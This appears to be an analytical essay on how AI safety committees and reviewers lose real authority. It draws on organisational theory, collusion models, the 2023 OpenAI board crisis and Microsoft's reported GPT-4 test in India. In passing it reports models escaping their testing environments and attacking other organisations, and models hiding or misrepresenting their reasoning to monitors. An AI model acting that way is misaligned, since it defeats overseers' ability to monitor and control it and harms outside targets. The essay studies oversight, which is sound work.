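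These findings only partly fit Meyer and Rowan's theory. If employers wanted audits mainly for show, we would expect many to post flattering ones, but most posted nothing. Posting an audit carried a legal risk, while staying silent carried very little. Their silence looks more like calculation or neglect than ceremony. The findings better fit the theory's prediction that outsiders will avoid looking too closely.

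The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department.

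None of this shows that anyone at the department wanted the law to fail. Inexperience or a lack of staff would produce much the same record. But the reason hardly matters to an employer deciding whether to post an unflattering audit.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warned clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a new commissioner with more money and staff. Since December 2025, New York State's Human Rights Law has also expressly allowed claims based on discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. An employer whose tool scores badly in its audit now has more reason to replace the tool, but also to keep the audit private.

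### Could more regulation mean less control?

In decoupling theory, an ineffective committee is mostly harmless to the work, because people carry on as they would have without it. Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, arguing that adding oversight structures can weaken an organisation's control over its AI systems. He describes four ways this might happen.

The first problem is fragmentation. In one example of an AI lending system, separate teams handle infrastructure, regulations, legal liability, data and results, so it becomes unclear who can order a change. The second is symbolic expansion, in which the organisation adds visible bodies, such as advisory committees, that have no veto. The third is dependence on outside vendors, which leaves the organisation answerable for models it can't inspect or alter. The last is paralysis, in which so many people must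 approve an intervention that it comes too late.

Each of these seems plausible, but Frimpong offers six propositions for others to investigate and doesn't test any of them. He says the hypothesis applies most where AI systems are complex, organisations are fragmented and depend heavily on vendors, and overseers were already weak. Large banks and hospitals often fit that description, and regulators also watch them closely. A survey might therefore find heavy regulation and poor control in the same places even if neither caused the other.

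Two of the mechanisms also need more argument. The proposition about vendors links lost control to reliance on outside technology, but a company might choose that technology because it is cheaper, with or without regulation. The proposition about fragmentation treats less concentrated authority over an AI system as a loss, although oversight is sometimes meant to spread authority. If a product manager who could once release a model alone now needs a safety officer's agreement, authority is less concentrated, but the organisation may control the model better than before.

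Local Law 144 is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the main problem there was that employers could avoid the rule altogether. A fairer test would measure how quickly and how often overseers can stop or change a system before and after a new duty applies, and compare the results with those from similar organisations that the duty doesn't cover. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may make such a test possible once they begin.

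### When a symbolic office gains force

Decoupling can also end. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) follows an American urban elementary school where accountability had long existed mainly in official language, and teachers ran their classrooms largely as they liked. A new principal then took accountability literally and began monitoring teachers. Hallett calls this tightening of a loose link between policy and practice "recoupling".

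The teachers were distressed because they could no longer rely on routines they had used for years and weren't sure what the principal wanted. Many turned against her. Meyer and Rowan had predicted that real inspection would damage morale and confidence, and Hallett's school suggests that they were right. But the case also shows that a rule can go unused for years and still be available to someone who decides to enforce it. The principal would have had a harder time justifying what she did if the policy had never existed, even on paper.

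One school can't show how often recoupling happens, and it isn't always an improvement, since a badly designed rule may do less harm when people ignore it. There are small signs of recoupling in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city to comply with the law. They conclude that the law has the best chance of changing the industry if it makes employers stop and discuss what their tools do and whether they need them.

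An AI company's safety committee might gain force in a similar way if a new chair reads the test results and asks for any that are missing. But Hallett's principal had formal authority over the teachers she was checking. Members of a safety committee usually have no such authority over the executives who want the release, and may owe their positions to those executives.

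## Who really decides whether an AI system is released?

A safety committee may have a written right to stop a release and still leave the decision to the people who built the system. This can happen even if nobody threatens or deceives the committee. If its members don't know enough to disagree with the developers, following the developers' recommendation may be their most sensible option.

### How knowing less means deciding less

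*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It argues that real authority depends on who has information. Its model of a superior and a subordinate applies easily to a committee with a veto and a product team that wants to release an AI system.

Suppose the committee learns the relevant facts about a proposed release with probability E, and the team learns them, independently, with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

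- The committee learns the facts, with probability E, and makes its own choice.
- Only the team learns them, with probability (1−E)e. The team makes a proposal, and the committee follows it if it believes that their interests are close enough.
- Neither learns them, with probability (1−E)(1−e), and the project doesn't go ahead.

The team's real authority is therefore (1−E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The committee can veto any of 100 proposals, but it forms its own judgement on only 20. The team decides 72, and the other eight do not go ahead.

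Whether interests are "close enough" depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose the committee expects 95 of every 100 proposals to be sound, and that the company gains one unit from a sound release and loses ten from a harmful one. Approving all 100 without understanding them would gain 95 units and lose 50, which is better than blocking them all. If a harmful release loses 30 units instead, the losses rise to 150 and exceed the gains, so the committee should block whatever it doesn't understand. A committee that counts only the company's losses, and leaves out harm to everyone else, will defer to the team too often.

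One remedy is to raise E by giving the committee more time and staff, but the team might then investigate less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding things out when they expect their superior to overrule them. The third row below shows what might happen if the team responded this way.

| E | e | Committee decides | Team decides | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
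| 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The loss of initiative hurts a company that wants new products, but it may be acceptable for the sake of safety, because in the model a project that nobody has examined doesn't go ahead. In a company with a launch date, such a project might go ahead anyway. Whoever decides what happens by default when nobody understands a case has a kind of authority that the formula leaves out.

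Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase subordinates' real authority, including overload and urgent decisions. Both could occur in a release review. A committee will know less about each system if it has thirty to examine, or if it receives the test results on Thursday for a launch on Monday.

These numbers are invented, and E and e would be hard to measure in a real company. The committee's knowledge also isn't independent of the team's if the team writes the report that the committee reads. More importantly, the model doesn't account for fear. Committee members who know a system is dangerous but approve it because the chief executive wants it have a different problem from members who never found out.

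### Advice, trust and control of the unknown

An organisational chart doesn't show who has the information. David Krackhardt, who studies social networks, and Jeffrey Hanson recommended in *Informal Networks* (1993) that managers ask their staff directly. Managers can map the advice network by asking people whom they go to for help with their work, and the trust network by asking whom they would trust with their concerns.

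The two maps can look very different. At a computer company that Krackhardt and Hanson describe, the chief executive chose a technical expert to lead a strategy group. Many colleagues went to him for advice, but hardly any trusted him, and the group struggled. The chief executive then asked a widely trusted colleague to share the lead. A safety officer could easily be in the expert's position. Engineers might bring her technical questions for years but never tell her about a bad test result until it is in the official report.

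People who understand an organisation's informal network also seem to have more power. In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), Krackhardt studied a firm of 36 people and found that those who knew more accurately who sought advice from whom had a greater reputation for power. He found no such link for accuracy about friendships. This was one small firm, and powerful people may have a more accurate picture because they see more of what goes on.

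The French sociologist Michel Crozier traced power to control over uncertainty, a narrower source than information in general. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), he described state tobacco factories where rules governed almost everything, from pay to promotion. Machine breakdowns were the main exception, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. Production workers depended on them, and supervisors didn't understand the repairs well enough to control them. The maintenance workers protected this position by keeping repair instructions from everyone else. They had power over people who didn't report to them because they controlled the one important uncertainty that the rules had left.

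Before an AI company releases a system, the important uncertainty may be whether the system is dangerous. If only four researchers can run and interpret the relevant test, Crozier's argument suggests that they should have considerable power, even over a product team with a much larger budget. But the maintenance workers had power because a broken machine made no cigarettes, whereas an AI system still works when its safety test is unfinished. The researchers' knowledge therefore gives them power only if somebody refuses to release the system without their results.

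### Product managers and the launch date

Research on AI companies mostly describes people in a weaker position than Crozier's maintenance workers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on making AI systems fair, safe, private and transparent. The studies date from 2018 to August 2025 and use evidence collected from people in industry. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

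Responsible-AI staff often have to fit their work into timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams set. Participants in some studies said they had time only for superficial bias checks. Managers assign engineers to building the system first, and leaders push back when an evaluation would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups generally find it harder than large companies to support responsible-AI work at all.

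Much of this pressure reaches reviewers through product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and usually keep its schedule. A product manager may have no formal authority over a safety reviewer, but if she sets the launch for the first of the month and hands over the system on the twenty-fifth, she has largely decided how much the reviewer can find out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has lowered E without having to argue with anyone about safety.

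She may not be hostile to the reviewer either. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees described engineers and product managers as mostly agreeable and happy to help, but still struggled to get their recommendations carried out because leaders hadn't given them the authority or resources.

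Ali and colleagues identify three obstacles to ethics work. Companies organised power around product launches, so an ethics measure that might delay one was at risk of being dropped. They rewarded measurable results, and harms that didn't occur are hard to measure. They also reorganised their teams constantly, which cut ethics staff off from the colleagues they relied on. This is particularly damaging where people depend on influence to get things done, because an ethics specialist whose contacts have all moved has to rebuild that influence, while a product manager who changes teams keeps her launch date. Ethics staff who persisted despite these obstacles took on personal risk.

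The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to. All the participants were describing their own importance and how others neglected it, so their accounts are probably not fully impartial.

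The same weakness affects the larger review. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. Researchers mostly asked the same kind of employee the same kind of question, so the findings are not fully independent, and specialists in almost any field would say that their employer underfunds it. The complaint is still hard to dismiss because it has recurred across studies since 2019, especially when it includes specific claims about deadlines and staffing.

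There are also signs of improvement. Studies from before 2023 tended to find that checks for bias depended on individual enthusiasts remembering to do them. More recent ones describe specialised jobs, established testing procedures, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Deng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, report both this progress and a continuing lack of resources. Both can be true, because a company can create a proper review process and still give it too little time.

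### Review boards without a vote

Some formal committees lack the means to make decisions, though a committee should be in a stronger position than a lone specialist. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms inside their organisation.

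Three of the eight boards, one in government, one in health care and one at a technology company, had no decision power. The technology company's board reviewed documentation as part of the release process, and the company hadn't yet settled how to measure the board's usefulness. The other five boards could make decisions, by majority, unanimity, consensus or a ruling from the co-chairs. Each of the two finance boards examined every model and had to approve it before anyone could use it.

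Whether board members are volunteers may also matter. At the three organisations where membership was part of someone's job, the board had decision power. Of the five boards that relied on volunteers, three had no decision power. Eight boards are far too few to establish a pattern, but organisations that want a board to make decisions would plausibly also give its members time to do so. One interviewee said volunteers struggled to contribute on time because their main jobs came first.

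A vote doesn't guarantee real authority, as Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic shows, and a purely advisory board might have considerable authority if executives always take its advice. Hadley and colleagues consider review boards among the more effective forms of internal governance, mainly on the basis of what participants said. The boards' own measures of success vary in quality. One board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is a useful measure, but it also counted approvals, and a board could score well on that by approving everything. Another organisation used the absence of public failures, which could equally be due to luck.

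### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a great deal of formal authority and tried to use it. The company was a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit, and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

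Their decision lasted less than a week. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

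OpenAI's directors kept their legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not make several hundred people work for a different one. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model does not face this problem, because the subordinates do not leave together. Crozier's factories are a closer comparison, because power there came from controlling an important uncertainty. After the directors dismissed the chief executive, the main uncertainty was whether OpenAI would have any staff by the end of the month, and the staff and Microsoft controlled the outcome.

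Altman clearly had a lot of support, but the letter isn't a reliable measure of it, because employees may have signed for other reasons. They were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Some may have signed simply because nearly everyone around them had.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly and hadn't warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry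 or given Altman a chance to respond.

On that account, the directors handled a personnel decision badly, and the revolt corrected it. The employees might even count as a useful check on four directors who hadn't thought through their decision. Toner and McCauley drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

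Toner added on a podcast the same month that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the chairman, replied that the investigation had concluded that safety concerns hadn't caused the dismissal. That doesn't fully answer her, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous, and if it can't trust what he reports about safety, it can't oversee safety. The investigators also worked for a board created by the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want the full report but not to assume that they were wrong.

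In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors, drawing much of it from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He also said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

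Sutskever was a participant recalling events from two years before, but he has no obvious gain from this account. If he is right, informal ties shaped the vote as well as its reversal. The directors had held the same formal powers all year, but he thought they couldn't use them until enough of Altman's friends had left. His evidence also suggests that the directors had a poor understanding of who trusted whom in their own company, and that they relied on second-hand information for their biggest decision.

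The crisis shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors both oppose. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because the directors weren't trying to stop a release. Employees might not threaten to resign over a three-month delay to a product, and some would probably welcome the delay.

### Warnings and second thoughts in 2026

Subordinates can also have the important information but no influence. In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times investigation *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the company's models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities, or doing enough to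 secure them. The reporters saw the messages, and write that executives ignored them.

The Straits Times republished the article with an AI-generated summary that gives release deadlines as the reason for the inaction. According to the summary, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence of executives' motives, so the deadlines are best treated as a plausible explanation for now.

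Hindsight also makes these e-mails look more exceptional than they may have been. Executives at a large AI company presumably receive many warnings, and reporters go looking for the ones that came before a disaster. Whether better monitoring would have prevented the attacks is a separate question. But the case shows a limit to the idea that information brings real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior follows an informed subordinate when their interests are close. An executive who wants to release a product may think that the product team shares his goal and the security staff do not. He then trusts the product team's view that the product is ready over the security staff's view that it isn't, even if the security staff know more.

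By November the disagreement had spread well beyond two people. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees of frontier developers thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

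The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most of the staff at either company think. They also disagreed among themselves. Some believed researchers would find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An executive who overrules one of these groups may be siding with the other, so it would be unfair to call that ignoring the experts.

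Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. If so, even the product team may know much less than it thinks. With E at 0.1 and e at 0.5, neither side would understand the system in 45% of cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, uninformed parties leave such a project alone, but a company that has already spent heavily on training will find that difficult.

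Written safety policies can affect a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It is less clear how much the policy influenced the decision, since the company had just been through a very public security failure and had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and it began a limited release of Astra in early September.

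Both companies told Mills they were prepared to go slower. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could reduce the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow more security work, and that it might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company.

Some of Mills's sources would prefer the companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. A committee that can only veto public releases would then have no say over those models, and a company's own engineers could be using its most dangerous system every day without the committee having reviewed it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

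## How do side deals get around an oversight duty?

An overseer who knows that a system is dangerous and has nothing to fear from objecting may still approve it in exchange for something she wants. In such a side deal, she might get cash, support for a promotion, or funding for two more researchers.

### Tirole's model of collusion

Jean Tirole, who co-developed the model of real authority, had already analysed such side deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). His model has a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who gathers information about the agent for the principal.

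The agent knows how productive he is. The principal sees only his output, which also depends on his effort, so a highly productive agent can work less and pass for a less productive one. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of his productivity, which she can hide but can't forge. If she has proof that he could produce more, he would give up part of what he gains by working less to have her hide it.

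The principal can prevent this bargain by rewarding the supervisor for proof at least as generously as the agent would reward her for silence. In Tirole's model, the principal foresees every such bargain and writes contracts that make it pointless, so nobody pays a bribe, but the precautions are costly. Tirole argues that coalitions can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and communication within the organisation.

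In an AI company, the directors could be the principal, a product team the agent and a safety reviewer the supervisor. Her proof might be a failed safety test, which the team would like her to leave out of her report. A simplified condition, which leaves out most of Tirole's model, shows when she would report it:

w − c ≥ kΔ − qF

- w is her reward for reporting the result.
- c is what reporting costs her career.
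- Δ (delta) is what the product team gains if she suppresses the result.
- k is the share of that gain that the team can pass on to her as favours.
- q is the chance that somebody discovers the suppression.
- F is the penalty she then suffers.

Suppose the team gains 10 if the reviewer suppresses a result, and can pass 30 per cent of that gain to her. She gets 2 for reporting the result but loses 1 in career prospects. With no outside check, reporting is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her and silence is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she suppresses the result. An outside check with a 25 per cent chance of catching her and a penalty of 10 lowers the value of silence to 3 − (0.25 × 10) = 0.5, so she reports it. The numbers are invented, but varying them shows which remedies stop working when the assumptions change slightly.

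| Situation | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 1 | 3 | Suppressed |
| No outside check and no career cost | 2 | 3 | Suppressed |
| Outside check | 1 | 0.5 | Reported |
| Same check, but the team gains 30 | 1 | 6.5 | Suppressed |

Protecting the reviewer's career isn't enough here, because the favours are still worth more than the reward. The outside check works, but only by a small margin, and it fails once the team's gain rises above about 11.7. If the gain is 30, the chance of discovery has to reach 80 per cent for the check to work. A check strong enough for a minor product may therefore be too weak for the company's most valuable launch. The penalty also has to fall on the reviewer herself, because a large fine on the company won't influence her much if she expects to be working somewhere else by then.

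The share k is below 1 because a product team can't simply hand over part of a successful launch. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes losses in side deals to the supervisor's risk aversion and finds that they vary with the stakes, so the fixed 30 per cent used here is a simplification.

The supervisor in Tirole's model has proof, but a safety reviewer often has weaker evidence, such as a test that the model failed on two runs out of ten. She can call this noise without obviously lying, so she is less likely to be caught. Weak evidence also complicates paying her to report problems, since she could exaggerate them to earn the reward. And the formula leaves out conscience, although plenty of reviewers would report a dangerous result whatever the consequences for themselves.

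A more basic difficulty is that the principal in the model wants to know the truth, and a real one may not. If a chief executive wants the launch as much as the product team does, and he also sets the reviewer's pay, the people who benefit from her silence control both sides of the inequality. Someone outside that group then has to provide the reward or the penalty.

The reviewer could also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring, rather than to misreport her findings. It shows that the principal can ignore such payments if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. An automated test that runs overnight may meet that condition, but a two-month evaluation by scarce specialists probably doesn't. A reviewer who never commissions the evaluation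 has no failed result to hide, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether she did somebody a favour or ran out of time.

### Favours without an agreement

In Tirole's model, the supervisor and agent can rely on each other to honour a side deal. In practice, a reviewer can't sue a product manager who breaks a promise to promote her. But people who deal with each other repeatedly can keep side deals without a contract, because each would lose future favours by breaking one.

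Suppose a product manager gains 3 from a lenient review and loses 2 by doing the reviewer a favour in return. If she doesn't return the favour, she saves 2 once, but the reviewer becomes strict and she misses a net gain of 1 at every later review. If p is the chance that both will still be in their jobs at the next review, her expected loss is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the 2 she saved when p is two-thirds or more. The manager therefore keeps returning favours if she expects the relationship to last, but has little reason to if one of them is about to leave.

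A manager and a reviewer can exchange favours for leniency without ever mentioning it. After a lenient review, the manager might invite the reviewer to a planning meeting, lend her an engineer or praise her to a vice-president. After a strict one, the manager stays polite but has no time for her. The reviewer soon learns that leniency brings favours, though both could truthfully deny having made a deal. If other reviewers come to expect the same treatment and think badly of anyone who spoils the arrangement, it has become an informal institution.

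The sociologist Melville Dalton described such an arrangement in *Men Who Manage* (1959). The head office of an American industrial firm ordered surprise counts of spare parts at one of its plants. The inspectors didn't want to make enemies of the department heads, so they phoned ahead with the time and route, and the heads moved surplus parts out of the way. Nobody had to pay the inspectors, who kept their colleagues' goodwill, and the head office still received its counts.

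Rotating reviewers would lower p and weaken these exchanges. But a new reviewer knows less about the systems and has fewer contacts, and engineers often mention a bad test result because they know the reviewer. Most favours at work are harmless. A reviewer who gets on well with a product team may be lenient because its systems are good, so friendliness alone is poor evidence of a side deal.

### Waivers, labels and contract terms

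A waiver is permission to depart from a rule in a particular case. Suppose an AI company's policy requires a test for leaks of personal data, but the test isn't ready, so a reviewer waives it for one release. If the waiver has no expiry date, the next team can rely on it too. The product teams will be grateful if the reviewer leaves her old decision alone, and she can do so without ever having to approve anything dangerous again.

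NASA's space shuttle programme is a documented case of waivers becoming routine. After seals in a booster rocket eroded on a flight in 1985, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it before every flight up to and including Challenger's last, in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster criticised these waivers. It didn't find that anyone had granted them in exchange for a favour, and officials can start waiving a safeguard routinely without one.

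Another possible bargain is to launch now and fix the problem later. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023 despite reported warnings from OpenAI, and shortly afterwards limited how many replies a user could get in one session, according to Jacob Roach of Digital Trends. Microsoft then gradually relaxed the limit as it refined the model. In this case the fixes did follow, and there is no evidence that an overseer received anything for agreeing to launch first. Such a promise is risky because the product team needs the reviewer less after the launch. If she approves the release in return for a fix next month, she gives up her bargaining power before the team has done anything.

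OpenAI described a more careful arrangement for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal said he realised time for testing would be tight, so in April he and company leaders agreed on a "fallback plan". If the evaluations found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is the company's own account, and the plan depended on someone being willing to call a result alarming days before a launch. But the plan gave executives a way to respond to a bad result without cancelling the launch, so the product team had less to gain from suppressing one.

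Staff can also avoid a duty by changing a system's label. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry describes "sensitive uses" as those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of these uses and take additional governance steps. Sorting uses by risk is sensible, since nobody has time to review everything equally closely, but it lets whoever applies the label decide whether the extra steps happen.

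The EU AI Act has a similar boundary. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that a system in one of the listed high-risk areas isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment, and a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A firm might reasonably treat software that copies job applications into a standard format as procedural. If engineers added a score for each applicant a year later, and the compliance officer left the old assessment in place because they owed the sales director a favour, that would be a side deal and very probably a breach of the Act once the duties apply. No such case is on record yet, and some firms will misclassify their systems in good faith because the boundary is hard to interpret.

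In another hypothetical deal, a safety lead trades her sign-off for headcount. She has been asking for two more researchers for a year. The vice-president who wants a release controls the budget, and he approves both posts in the week that she signs. She may believe that two researchers will prevent more harm over the next year than delaying this release would, and she may be right. But the directors who read her signature as a judgement about the system don't know that the new posts influenced it. She could disclose the trade in her recommendation and let them decide whether to accept it. The company could also take control of her budget away from the people whose products she reviews.

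Bargains between companies are usually explicit. A vendor's contract can restrict what the other side may disclose, as can the exit agreements that some employers ask departing staff to sign. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission. These restrictions are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s embarrassed Oracle. In AI, Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading developers' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

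A clause that stops a customer from testing at all would do more damage. Suppose a hospital gets a discount on a diagnostic tool and agrees not to test it independently. Its doctors could still override the tool, but they would have no systematic way of learning when they should. A private contract can't cancel the hospital's statutory duties under Article 26, but this one would make them harder to carry out. Vendors have legitimate reasons to restrict testing, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a shared service running, but a contract could protect those interests by requiring notice of a test or limiting its scale. Contracts can also give a vendor a financial reason to resist a safety requirement, as Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines did.

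### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Several accounts describe Microsoft bypassing a release review that it had helped to design. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that reached agreed capability thresholds were to be reviewed before their first release or "downstream deployment" (use in another product). Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

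In November 2022, four months before GPT-4's public release, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney, which had called the user "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The post suggests that Microsoft was then testing a chatbot on people in India, but it doesn't identify the model behind it.

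Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made the same claim in the New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft reportedly denied using GPT-4 at first, then confirmed it.

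A month later, on 7 May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She said the model didn't present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful.

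Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so they presumably expected her evidence to help their case. But she also accepted under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's own AI company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Sam Altman, and that Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in India.

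These accounts may share some sources, but together they make it likely that Microsoft exposed users in India to a version of GPT-4 before the joint board had reviewed it. Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be accurate, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the public release, though the statement doesn't mention an exception.

It is much less clear why the test went ahead. Staff at Microsoft may have thought that a limited trial didn't count as a deployment, or they may have decided that the review could wait. If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft broke a joint rule on its own and no overseer traded anything. It would have been a side deal if, for example, somebody at OpenAI had agreed to overlook the breach to keep Microsoft's goodwill, but none of these accounts establishes that. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft would also have made a serious penalty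 hard to impose, so F in the simplified condition was probably small.

The chance that OpenAI's directors would find out may also have been small. Tasha McCauley, then a director, reportedly learned of the test informally. She told the court that the board did not trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, which fits WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down.

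### When is an exception legitimate?

A company that never allowed exceptions would sometimes make its systems less safe. Suppose engineers discover that attackers can extract customers' data from a chatbot. They have a fix, but company policy requires a two-week review of every change to the model. Waiving the review is probably right, even though the product team also benefits.

Recording a waiver of the oversight duty in the board's records, with the reason and the reviewer's name, lets someone who doesn't benefit from it ask questions. Publishing the details immediately could help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding them from the directors. A waiver is suspect if the people involved would be embarrassed to write down the real reason for it.

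Somebody also has to be able to revoke the waiver in practice. Once millions of people use a product, withdrawing it is much harder than delaying it would have been. An expiry date helps because the waiver ends unless somebody justifies renewing it, so a reviewer doesn't have to start an argument with the product team to restore the rule. But teams may get renewals automatically, as the shuttle managers effectively did.

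Many people at NASA could see the shuttle waivers, and officials had the power to withdraw them. But astronauts, who bore the risk, testified afterwards that they hadn't known about the problem with the seals. An exception needs a stronger justification when it benefits one group and puts another at risk, especially if the second group doesn't know. A chatbot's users can't realistically vote on each waiver, so an overseer has to consider their interests for them, and she can't do that impartially if the product team is giving her something in return for the waiver.

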